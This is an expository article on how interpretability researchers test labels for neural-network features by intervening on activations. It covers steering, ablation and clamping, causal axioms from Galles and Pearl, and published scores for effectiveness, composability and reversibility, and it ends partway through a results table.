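# Effectiveness, Composability and Reversibility as Tests of Neural Network Features

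## Features, labels and interventions on activations

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Much of it concerns features, which are parts of a network's internal state to which researchers assign a meaning, such as "past tense" or "refusal". This meaning, or label, is a hypothesis that researchers can test by changing the feature while the network runs and comparing the result with the one expected from the label. Three criteria apply to such a test. Effectiveness means that the change has the expected result. Composability means that the joint result of several changes follows from their separate results. Reversibility means that an opposite change has the opposite result, or that an inverse change restores the original state.

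### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, this vector has 4,096 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer work on a running sum known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out its normalisation steps, as

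h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the stream as it enters the layer. The attention module, Attn, moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron, MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the stream: its value at any depth is the embedding of the input token plus everything that the modules have added since. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory.

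Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add a vector to it partway through a run, and the later layers will process the result as they would any other sum. But each later module multiplies the stream by its own weight matrices, so the added vector will have little effect on the output if those matrices map its direction to nearly zero, even if that direction carries a lot of information.

### What a feature is

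A neuron, a single entry of the activation vector, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of meaning. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions and therefore gives them overlapping directions.

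Researchers therefore look for more general kinds of features. The simplest is a direction, which is a vector v of length 1. The projection of an activation h onto v, given by the dot product h·v, measures how strongly the feature is present. Several directions span a subspace, as directions for "past", "present" and "future" might for tense. A feature can also be one coordinate in a new description of the activation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cover all these cases with one definition in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They apply an invertible function F to the activation and define a feature as a chosen set of coordinates of F(h). The features are neurons if F leaves h unchanged, and directions at right angles to each other if F is a rotation.

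### How researchers find and label features

The cheapest method is the difference of means. One collects activations on past-tense sentences and on present-tense sentences, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h on past) − mean(h on present)

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, applied a refinement of this idea to 1,543 sentences labelled for tense and aspect. They multiplied the mean activation of each class by the pseudo-inverse of that class's covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions along which sentences of the same tense vary a lot. The directions they computed separately for past, present and future were nearly at right angles to each other.

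A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a network's activations. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned, and g turns the scores Wh + b into a prediction. Training the probe does not change the network. After training, the rows of W can serve as feature directions. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the best tense probes of Klerings and colleagues reached the maximum F1 score of 1.0 (F1 combines precision and recall).

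Both methods need to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

Here vᵢ are the dictionary directions, fᵢ(x) is how active each one is, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. In the standard version, training minimises the squared length of ε plus a penalty on the total size of the fᵢ, which drives most of them to zero. Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and found coordinates that were active on past-tense verbs in many languages.

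A learned alignment map starts with a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, for example that it adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Distributed alignment search, a method that Mueller and colleagues include in their benchmark, learns orthogonal directions such that transplanting the values along them from one sum to another changes the answer as a change in the carry would. Because the method is trained to make these interventions succeed, only inputs outside the training data can serve as a fresh test.

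When the search begins from a concept, that concept is the label. An SAE coordinate initially has only an index number and must be labelled afterwards. Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and list the passages on which the coordinate is most active. A person or a language model then describes what those passages have in common. Brinkmann and colleagues inspected activation patterns by hand and chose, for each grammatical concept, the coordinate whose pattern was easiest to interpret. Labels can also come from the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to list the tokens that the direction would favour if no further layers intervened.

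### Four interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations during a run, and the remaining layers then compute as usual. Suppose v is a unit direction labelled "past tense", and h·v is 1 at some position in "It is snowing" and 6 at the same position in "It was snowing".

**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 5 the projection for the present-tense sentence rises from 1 to 6. The suitable α depends on the model. Klerings and colleagues needed values of 5 to 25 in Llama and 100 to 250 in Qwen, whose activation vectors are generally longer. The effect also depends on which tokens are steered. In one task, Llama had to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." after two examples of repetition. Steering towards the past at the generated token just before the verb gave "It was snowing." Applying the same vector at the last verb token of the prompt changed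 nothing, and applying it at every generation step produced a sentence that began "It was a day". Steering may therefore fail because the label is wrong, or only because the vector was applied at the wrong position or strength.

**Ablation** by projection removes whatever the activation contains along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Ablation sets the projection to 0 on every input. In the example, 0 is lower than the value on either sentence, so ablating "past" is not the same as writing "present". If the label is right, ablation should remove one influence toward past-tense verbs, but the label doesn't specify which tense the model will use instead. Klerings and colleagues added the direction of the target tense and projected out the direction of the original one.

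**Clamping** sets an SAE coordinate j to a chosen value c. The naive way would be to change fⱼ, rebuild the activation from the dictionary and hand the result to the next layer. That would also discard ε(x), so the output could change for reasons unrelated to tense. Brinkmann and colleagues kept the error term in place, which makes the whole operation equal to

x′ = x + (c − fⱼ(x)) vⱼ

Written this way, clamping is steering by an amount that depends on the input. If c equals the coordinate's current value, nothing changes (a null intervention). If c is 0, the coordinate's contribution disappears, which is the SAE form of ablation. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, handle the error ε differently. They run the model once on the full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without the feature, so ε is missing from both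 runs and cancels out of the comparison. For tense, Brinkmann and colleagues set c to a multiple of the largest value they had observed and had the model translate a sentence. If the label is correct, a present-tense sentence should come out in the past tense.

An **interchange intervention** takes the new value from a second input. Let h be the activation on a base sentence and g the activation on a source sentence. For a single direction,

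h′ = h + (g·v − h·v)v

An interchange with "It is snowing" as base and "It was snowing" as source moves the projection from 1 to 6, as steering with α = 5 did. But if a different present-tense sentence starts at 2, steering moves it to 7, while the interchange still sets it to the source's value of 6. In general, one computes F(h) and F(g), copies the chosen coordinates from F(g) into F(h), and applies the inverse of F. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the sum 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1, and 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. If the chosen coordinates encode the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The method is appealing because the feature only takes values that it has on real inputs. The term "activation patching" often refers to the same operation, though it also covers replacement by zeros or noise, and many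 studies patch the entire activation at a position instead of one feature in it.

### Two claims in one label

Someone who labels a feature "past tense" claims that it is active when the text is in the past tense, and that its activity pushes later computation towards output that fits the past tense, such as "was" instead of "is". Barez and colleagues include both claims in their definition of a feature, which must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" its concept. Difference of means, probes and top-activating examples test only the first claim.

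Being able to recover a property from activations implies little about whether the model uses it, as tense shows. The tense probes of Klerings and colleagues scored above 0.9 on the embeddings, before any layer of the model had processed them. Words such as "was" and "is" mark tense, so a classifier can recover it from almost any vector that preserves the words. Whether later layers use the direction the classifier found depends on their weights, which probing does not test. The classifier may also have found something that only correlates with tense.

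Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image transformer to count between one and ten objects, then trained probes to read the total from individual image patches. In the final layers, probes on patches containing an object recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing such a patch's activation with its counterpart from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. They suggest that by that depth, attention has stopped carrying information from the patches to the special token that holds the model's prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but transplanting one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The null result in the final layers should be interpreted cautiously, because the background patches there carried the count too,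 and Barez and colleagues point out that removing one copy of redundant information may change nothing even though the model uses it.

In language models the separation is less sharp. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B and ranked SAE features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both lists. When the model was instructed to answer falsely, ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of its answers. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The 27% is partly a selection effect, because the shared features had been chosen for their influence on the answer.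 When the rankings used one half of the data and the ablations used the other, the rates were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. So the probe-only features did affect the answer, but weakly.

The tokens that activate a feature sometimes differ from those it makes the model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored SAE features in two Gemma-2 models against the tokens that the logit lens lists for them. The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are on the list, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature increases the model's chance of producing a listed token. A feature for "primary" scored 0.82 on input and practically zero on output. Amplified strongly, it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the preceding word had been "primary". The label correctly described what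 the feature detects, but it would have been wrong as a prediction of what the model would write. A feature for "hair" showed the opposite pattern. None of its top-activating tokens was a word for hair, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Features rarely scored high on both measures.

The "hair" feature also shows that the inference fails in the other direction. Steering with a vector can produce past-tense sentences even if that vector is seldom active when the model reads or writes the past tense by itself. The output claim then holds, but the input claim does not. An intervention also does not settle the output claim if only a probe on the altered activation registers the change. Brinkmann and colleagues observed anecdotally that some SAE features with a large effect on a grammar probe had no comparable effect on the model's generated text. This can happen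 because the model's own computation does not pass through the probe.

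## The three criteria and where they come from

Effectiveness and reversibility take their names from the mathematics of causal models, which also has a property called composition. All three are axioms there, meaning that every intervention on a causal model obeys them. Researchers in image generation later turned the axioms into measurements of how well a system obeys them. Tests of language-model features resemble these measurements more than the axioms, and two of the terms have changed meaning.

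### The axioms of Galles and Pearl

A causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. *Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) gives an example with five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and from background conditions that the model takes as given. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. To switch the sprinkler on, one replaces the equation by which the season controls it with "sprinkler = on" and solves the other equations as before. The pavement gets wet, but the season stays the same.

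Write Y[x] for the value of Y after an intervention has set X to x, and Y[x, w] for its value after interventions have set X to x and W to w. The background conditions are the same throughout. Galles and Pearl stated three axioms for such values in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). The first is effectiveness:

X[x, w] = x

A variable has the value to which one sets it, whatever else one sets at the same time. The second axiom, composition, concerns interventions that make no difference:

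if W[x] = w, then Y[x, w] = Y[x]

If W would have the value w anyway, setting it to w leaves every other variable as it was. When the sprinkler is already on because it is summer, switching it on by hand does not make the pavement wetter. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) uses a one-way version, in which Y keeps the value y if it had that value before W was set. A footnote in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) attributes the two-way version to Galles and Pearl and adds that it follows from the one-way version and the other axioms.

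The third axiom, reversibility, matters only when two variables influence each other:

if Y[x, w] = y and W[x, y] = w, then Y[x] = y

Price and quantity in a market are a standard example. Suppose buyers want q = 10 − p units at price p, and sellers charge p = q + 2 for q units. If the government fixes the price at 6, buyers want 4 units. If it fixes the quantity at 4, the price is 6. Reversibility then implies that the market settles at 4 units and a price of 6 when nobody intervenes, which is also the solution to the two equations.

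Reversibility can fail if the equations have more than one solution. Galles and Pearl consider two on/off variables, x and y, each of which is on if the other is on or if a background switch u is on. When u is off, x and y can both be on or both be off. Setting x to "on" turns y on, and setting y to "on" turns x on, but both may be off without an intervention. Galles and Pearl's definition of a causal model excludes such systems by requiring the equations to have exactly one solution under all background conditions and after every intervention. With this requirement, all three axioms hold in every causal model.

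In a model without feedback, reversibility follows from composition, because at least one of W and Y has no influence on the other. If W does not influence Y, then Y already had the value y before W was set. If Y does not influence W, then W already had the value w, so by composition setting it to w changed nothing. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) extends the result to feedback-free models whose laws allow several outcomes, and concludes that reversibility has nothing to do with unique solutions as such. The usual association between the two therefore applies to deterministic equations.

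A transformer has no feedback within a run, because each layer computes only from earlier ones. The tokens it generates return to its input only at later steps, and Halpern points out that feedback disappears once each variable has a separate copy for each moment. The axioms therefore hold automatically for a language model's activations. Overwriting an activation gives it the new value, and overwriting it with its old value changes nothing. An experiment can refute only a label, such as the claim that one direction in the activations behaves like a variable for tense.

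### From axioms to measurements

*Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) evaluates systems that answer questions such as "What would this handwritten red 3 look like as a 7?" There is no real image to compare the answer with, because the writer never wrote that 7. But a correct answer must satisfy the axioms, and one can check whether an answer does so without knowing the correct one.

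They treat such a system as a function f, which takes an image x, its current attributes p (here the digit and its colour) and the requested attributes p\*, and returns a new image:

x\* = f(x, p, p\*)

Composition becomes a test with a null intervention. If the requested attributes are the current ones, the system should return the original image:

f(x, p, p) = x

The composition score is the average difference in pixel intensity between the original image and the result of the null intervention, so lower is better. Repeating the null intervention lets small errors accumulate. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, scored 5.98 on coloured digits after one null intervention and 17.36 after ten. An unrelated image with the same digit and colour differed from the original by 19.04, so after ten interventions the autoencoder had lost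 most of the handwriting's individual detail.

Reversibility becomes a round trip. One changes the attributes, then changes them back:

f(f(x, p, p\*), p\*, p) = x

Let an image be x = g(ε, p), where ε stands for everything the attributes p leave out, such as slant and stroke thickness. The derivation also assumes that only one ε fits a given image and its attributes. A perfect system then recovers that ε, draws g(ε, p\*), recovers the same ε from the new image, and returns to g(ε, p). If several values of ε fit, the system may pick a different one on the way back, so even a perfect system can fail to restore the original. Monteiro and colleagues concede that in most practical cases it is hard to know whether ε is unique. They assumed a unique ε in their experiments.

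To measure effectiveness, a separate classifier identifies the edited image's attributes, which should match the requested ones. The score's reliability therefore depends on the classifier. In one dataset, each digit nearly always came in its own range of colours. Classifiers trained on that data recognised the requested digit in 54% of one autoencoder's edits. When Monteiro and colleagues used classifiers trained on data without the correlation, the same autoencoder scored 97%. The ranking of the systems changed less than their scores.

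Later work on image counterfactuals has kept these measurements, though not always all three. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested only effectiveness and composition. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses "effectiveness" to mean how far the generated image shows the intended change, not the effect of a treatment in the world. Effectiveness in this sense is weaker than a claim about real-world causes, but less trivial than the axiom, because a generator can easily fail to draw the requested change.

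### How the terms changed their meaning

No paper seems to have introduced effectiveness, composability and reversibility together as criteria for language-model features, so they have no founding definition. Of the three, effectiveness has changed least from the original axiom, which states that a variable set to a value takes that value. Setting a feature's value is easy, so when applied to features, effectiveness means that the output then changes as the feature's label predicts.

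Composability differs more from its namesake, Pearl's composition. It concerns the joint effect of several real changes, whereas composition concerns setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway. The counterpart of composition in a language model is the null intervention, which is mainly a check on the procedure. Adding a direction with α = 0 passes by definition, but clamping an SAE coordinate to its current value can fail if the researcher forgets to restore the reconstruction error. The closest result to composability in Monteiro and colleagues is a lemma that they prove but do not turn into a score. Under this lemma, changing the digit and then the colour must give the same image as changing the colour and then the digit, since both orders end at the same ε with the same two new attributes. The lemma is weaker than composability, because two changes can give the same result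 in either order even if that result can't be predicted from their separate effects.

The axiom of reversibility concerns two variables that fix each other's values, and in deterministic models it rules out a second solution to the same equations. It does not describe a change over time. In a test of a feature, however, reversibility means undoing a change, or producing the opposite effect with the opposite change. A feature can fail that test even in a network without feedback, where the axiom holds trivially.

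Even in research on images, papers use the terms differently. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) edited brain scans to enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain, and then restored their original volume. Monteiro and colleagues would have called this a test of reversibility, but Vishnubhatla and colleagues discuss it under composition, as the analogue of a null intervention. It is therefore safer to compare papers by the operations they perform than by the terms they use.

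### Two directions in a plane

Suppose that activations have only two entries and that two features have the directions

a = (1, 0)

b = (0.6, 0.8)

Directions a and b both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Adding b to an activation therefore raises the reading along b by 1 and the reading along a by 0.6. If a stands for "past tense" and b for "formal", a change meant only to make the text more formal will also raise the past-tense reading.

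Clamping instead sets the reading along v to c, using h′ = h + (c − h·v)v. Starting from (0, 0), clamping a to 2 gives (2, 0). The reading along b is now 1.2, so clamping b to 1 subtracts 0.2b and gives (1.88, −0.16), which lowers the reading along a to 1.88. In the other order, clamping b to 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and clamping a to 2 then gives (2, 0.8), where the reading along b is 1.84 instead of 1. In both orders, the second clamp changes the reading set by the first. Only the activation (2, −0.25) has both target readings, and finding it requires solving for both at once.

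In the notation of the axioms, effectiveness requires X[x, w] = x, so setting W to w as well must not change X's value. Clamping two overlapping directions, a and b, in sequence breaks this rule because the second clamp changes the value set by the first. The change is proportional to a·b, so it disappears when the directions are at right angles. The tense directions of Klerings and colleagues were nearly at right angles.

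Ablating *a* turns both (3, 1) and (5, 1) into (0, 1), so we can restore the original only if we stored its first number beforehand.

Steering seems to do much better. For any activation h,

h + a + b = h + b + a

h + a − a = h

But this is true of all vectors, including random ones, so at the point of change it is no evidence for a label. The criteria have content only when one reads the effect further downstream, after the network has processed the change. Suppose that a later unit computes

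r = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)

from the two entries of the activation. Starting from (0, 0), adding a leaves r at 0, and so does adding b. Adding both produces (1.6, 0.8) and raises r to 0.9, so the joint effect is not the sum of the separate ones. Opposite changes needn't have opposite effects either: adding 2a raises r to 0.5, but subtracting 2a leaves it at 0. Networks contain many nonlinear units, some of which behave much like this one. Whether the effects of two features add up in a trained model, and whether its output recovers after a round trip, are therefore questions for experiments.

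### Why no single criterion is enough

An image editor that does nothing scores perfectly on composability and reversibility, because it returns the original image after a null intervention and after a round trip. Monteiro and colleagues included this editor in their comparison, along with an autoencoder without its encoder, which has no access to the original and generates a new image with the requested attributes. The results below are for changes of digit, with colour and digit uncorrelated in the training data.

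| Method | Requested digit recognised | Difference after null intervention | Difference after round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the input unchanged | 10.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder without encoder | 97.1% | 19.04 | 19.04 |
| Complete autoencoder | 98.7% | 5.98 | 7.67 |

With ten digits, 10.5% is about chance level. On effectiveness alone, the autoencoder that isn't given the original is nearly as good as the complete one. The method that does nothing would rank first if only the other two scores counted.

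An edit that does nothing is also a realistic failure. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, point out that a generator trained only to reconstruct its inputs can fail to make the requested change at all. In a language model, the same thing happens when one adds a vector that the later weight matrices map to nearly zero. Because the output hardly changes, the edit is easy to undo, and two such edits combine without interfering with each other. The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Replacing the entire activation at every position with activations from one fixed past-tense sentence may well produce the past tense, but the model will also lose the original sentence's content.

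In practice, methods that do better on one criterion often do worse on another. Monteiro and colleagues edited photographs of faces with a model that describes each image by 42 internal variables. When they kept all 42 from the original and requested a change to whether the person was smiling, effectiveness (F1) was 0.848 and a null intervention changed the image by 3.66. Keeping only 8 raised effectiveness to 0.933, but the null intervention then changed the image by 20.89. On the brain scans, one of Vishnubhatla and colleagues' two methods produced 82.1% of the requested change in volume and the other produced 46.8%. After the round trip, the perceptual difference from the original was 0.4345 for the more effective method and 0.0470 for the other.

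Such results show the need for a rule about which scores to compare. On photographs of faces, Vishnubhatla and colleagues did not rank a method on how well it preserved the original if it was about as effective as copying the input. Because the classifier made mistakes, copying had an effectiveness score (F1) of 0.007 for baldness and as much as 0.349 for sex. A low positive effectiveness score may therefore mean that the method made no edit.

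A model can get two good scores and still be faulty. One of their models produced nearly the same face for many requests, regardless of whose photograph it was given. Neither score revealed the problem, because the faces had the requested attribute and were an ordinary distance from the originals. Changing the attribute and then changing it back would probably reveal it, because a model that has turned two people into the same face cannot recover both.

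### Which changes count as interventions on a feature

A label can also pass every test because the researcher decides afterwards which tests were valid. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. On Omar's first attempt, B varies around 0, and Sofia replies that this was not the intervention she meant. On his second, B is 5 but A is always 1, and she objects that he must have intervened on A as well. On his third, B is 5 and A keeps its usual distribution, and Sofia says her prediction has come true.

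She would have reached this verdict even if B caused A, because she accepted an action as "setting B" only once the result agreed with her model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the data from before the intervention also passes every interventional test. They then show how easily one arrives at the rule. Suppose one requires the following of any way of matching actions to interventions:

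- An action whose results match those of an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions one is considering.
- An action that creates dependencies the model rules out does not count as an intervention.

Each requirement sounds reasonable, but together they imply Sofia's rule for every action that affects the measured quantities in any way. Making a model refutable therefore requires giving up at least one of them. Jørgensen and colleagues keep a further requirement, effectiveness, throughout. Under this requirement, an action that counts as setting B to 5 must at least make B equal 5.

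Effectiveness alone allows more than one action, as their cholesterol example shows. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their simplified model, a unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2 and a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Someone with data only on total cholesterol would predict that one more unit raises the score by 0.5. Adding a unit of either kind raises the total by 1, but the score rises by 2 if the unit is LDL and falls by 1 if it is HDL. Directions in activations have the same ambiguity. In the plane above, (2, 0) and (2, 0.8) both have a reading of 2 along a, but later layers may respond to them quite differently.

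One solution is to count only the smallest change that produces the required value. Galles and Pearl similarly defined an intervention as a minimal change to the model. For example, a child who is told to clean his face does not jump into the swimming pool. For a single direction, clamping is the smallest change, since no other activation with the chosen reading is closer to the original. But "smallest" depends on how the change is measured. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a figure can move to one of three places on the left, two with a reward and one with a penalty. A model predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. The prediction is correct if "going left" means choosing among the three places at random, but wrong if it means walking to the nearest one, which has the penalty. Similarly, the activation closest to the original may never occur when the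 network processes real text, so a researcher might have good reason to prefer an interchange intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the point to language models. Developers might try to make a model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles, and we have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention on honesty. They conclude that a causal theory of a model's behaviour has to specify what counts as an intervention, including how other attributes may or may not change.

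For a feature, this means specifying the direction, the layer, the token positions, the range of strengths and the permitted side effects before looking at the results. In the tense experiments of Klerings and colleagues, the same vector worked at one token position and not at another. If a setting counts as an intervention on tense only because it succeeded, then no result could show that the label "past tense" is wrong. Searching for a good setting is legitimate as long as the test uses different sentences from the search.

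## Effectiveness and how it is measured

Measuring effectiveness requires deciding where in the network to look for the change the label predicts, how to score that change, and what to compare the score with.

### Where to look for the effect

The changed activation shows only how large the disturbance was, regardless of what the added vector means. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measure this size with two numbers, the length of the new activation relative to the old one and the cosine of the angle between them. They subtracted a large multiple of a direction labelled "philosophy of mind" from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. The activations became 1.57 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64. Random directions at the same strength gave nearly identical values, 1.58 and 0.64, but the model answered differently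 when asked about its interests. It wrote about how to balance automation with "strategic patience" when the philosophy direction was subtracted, but still brought up the origin of the universe and the philosophy of mathematics under random directions.

One can test whether the network has processed the change by applying a probe to a later activation, or by checking which other SAE features have become active there. But the residual stream is a sum, so the added vector αv is still present in later layers, and a probe may detect it even if no module has responded to it. It is therefore better to subtract αv from the later activation before examining it. Even a real change in a later layer may not affect the generated text, as with the SAE features that changed a grammar probe's output in experiments by Brinkmann and colleagues.

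That leaves the output, which can be the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token or a whole generated text.

### Scores for the effect

The simplest score is the intervention success rate, the share of test inputs on which the output after the intervention matches the one predicted from the label. It suits predictions that are either right or wrong, for example that the model will answer 32 instead of 42. Some outputs would match the prediction even without the intervention, so one also needs the rate without it for comparison.

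A success rate misses effects that are too small to change the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) steered along SAE features that a statistical method had linked to a model's answers in tasks such as naming a country's capital. Even when the added vector was as long as the feature's largest observed contribution, the model's top choice for the first token of the answer changed in only 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the model.

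The change in the probability of a target token is a finer score. Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating one SAE feature raised this to 0.403, although "Turkish" was the model's first choice both times. Researchers often report the difference in log-probability instead, here ln 0.403 − ln 0.349 ≈ 0.14. If there are two candidate answers, they can use the logit difference

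m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that fits the label, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, define the effect of steering as the change in m. If the label is "honesty" and the question is whether the sky is often blue, y⁺ is "Yes" and y⁻ is "No". A positive change means that the model has moved towards "Yes", even if it still answers "No".

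Both scores look only at answers that the researcher has fixed in advance. They would not reveal that the model, left to write freely, now produces nonsense. They are also of little use for a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge", which a text can express in countless ways. For such labels, researchers let the model write and have a second language model judge the result. A judge that looked only for the concept would reward a text that repeats one word forever. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, therefore have the judge give 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept (c), for relevance to the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and combine them by the harmonic mean:

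S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

S is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, so a text that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0. A text with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

Each of these scores depends on the strength α. A dose-response curve plots the score against positive and negative values of α. If the label is right, the curve should rise as α increases from zero and fall as α decreases below zero, at least until the score reaches its limit or the text becomes incoherent.

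### Random controls and signs

Any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes. A matched random control estimates how much of the effect is due to size alone. In the Qwen experiment, subtracting the philosophy direction reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to 0.65 of its normal level. Random directions of equal size caused the same reduction, so it is not evidence about the feature. They did not cause the shift away from philosophical subjects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen stress that a random direction is not a neutral condition, so experiments have to compare what kind of change each direction causes, not just whether the output changes.

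Other real features provide a stricter control than random vectors. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares each SAE feature with up to three others from the same layer that have different labels but are active about as often and as strongly. Later layers may respond more to directions the model uses than to arbitrary ones, and a random vector would not control for that difference.

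The sign of the effect is a further check. A label predicts the direction in which the output moves, whereas a meaningless vector should move it the predicted way about half the time. Guo and colleagues steer both ways by a small step ε and compute

T = [F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)] / 2ε

where F is the log-probability of the answer. Subtracting the two results removes whatever they have in common. If steering in either direction lowers F by 0.1, the disturbance has merely made the answer less likely, and T is 0.

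### SAE features against prompts and simpler vectors

AxBench applies a judged score of this kind to many features and several methods. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from published labels of SAE features, so each concept came with a feature that was supposed to express it. For methods that need examples, a language model wrote texts containing each concept. The training set for each concept had 144 texts, half of which contained the concept.

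In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Half of the instructions were used to choose the best strength and the other half to measure the score. A separate test measured how well each method detects the concept in text. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. The averages over the four layers were as follows:

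| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the steering tests, "prompting" means that a language model wrote an instruction to bring in the concept, and this instruction came before the user's request. Its high score matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it isn't evidence against the labels, because prompting involves no claim about the model's internals. Difference of means is a fairer comparison with SAE features, because both methods add a vector in the same way and only the vector differs. Its average score was higher than that of SAE features, but it won only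 59% of the comparisons on individual concepts, with ties counted as half a win.

The bottom half of the table is more informative about labels. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors and nearly the worst at steering. Good detection therefore implied little about the effect on output across thousands of feature tests, not only in selected examples such as the "primary" feature of Arad and colleagues.

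Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to the labels, which an automatic procedure generated from activations. This procedure tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But anyone who uses a published label relies on the same procedure, so the result is a fair measure of the labels, if not of the features themselves. The comparison also doesn't include a random direction, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.165 an arbitrary vector would have achieved.

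### The same feature at different strengths

Researchers often confirm a label by steering at one strength that gives a good result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call this a single cell of a "steering grid", in which each column is a strength and each row is a direction (a feature, a set of features or a random direction). Each row gives the dose-response curve for its direction.

One Qwen feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most contained sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, and sampled 12 answers to each at every strength. They ran a similar test on a second feature, labelled "humans creating art", and measured philosophical vocabulary. Strengths are in units of activation length, which averages about 1,577 at this layer.

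| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Self-disclaimer": answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art": answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

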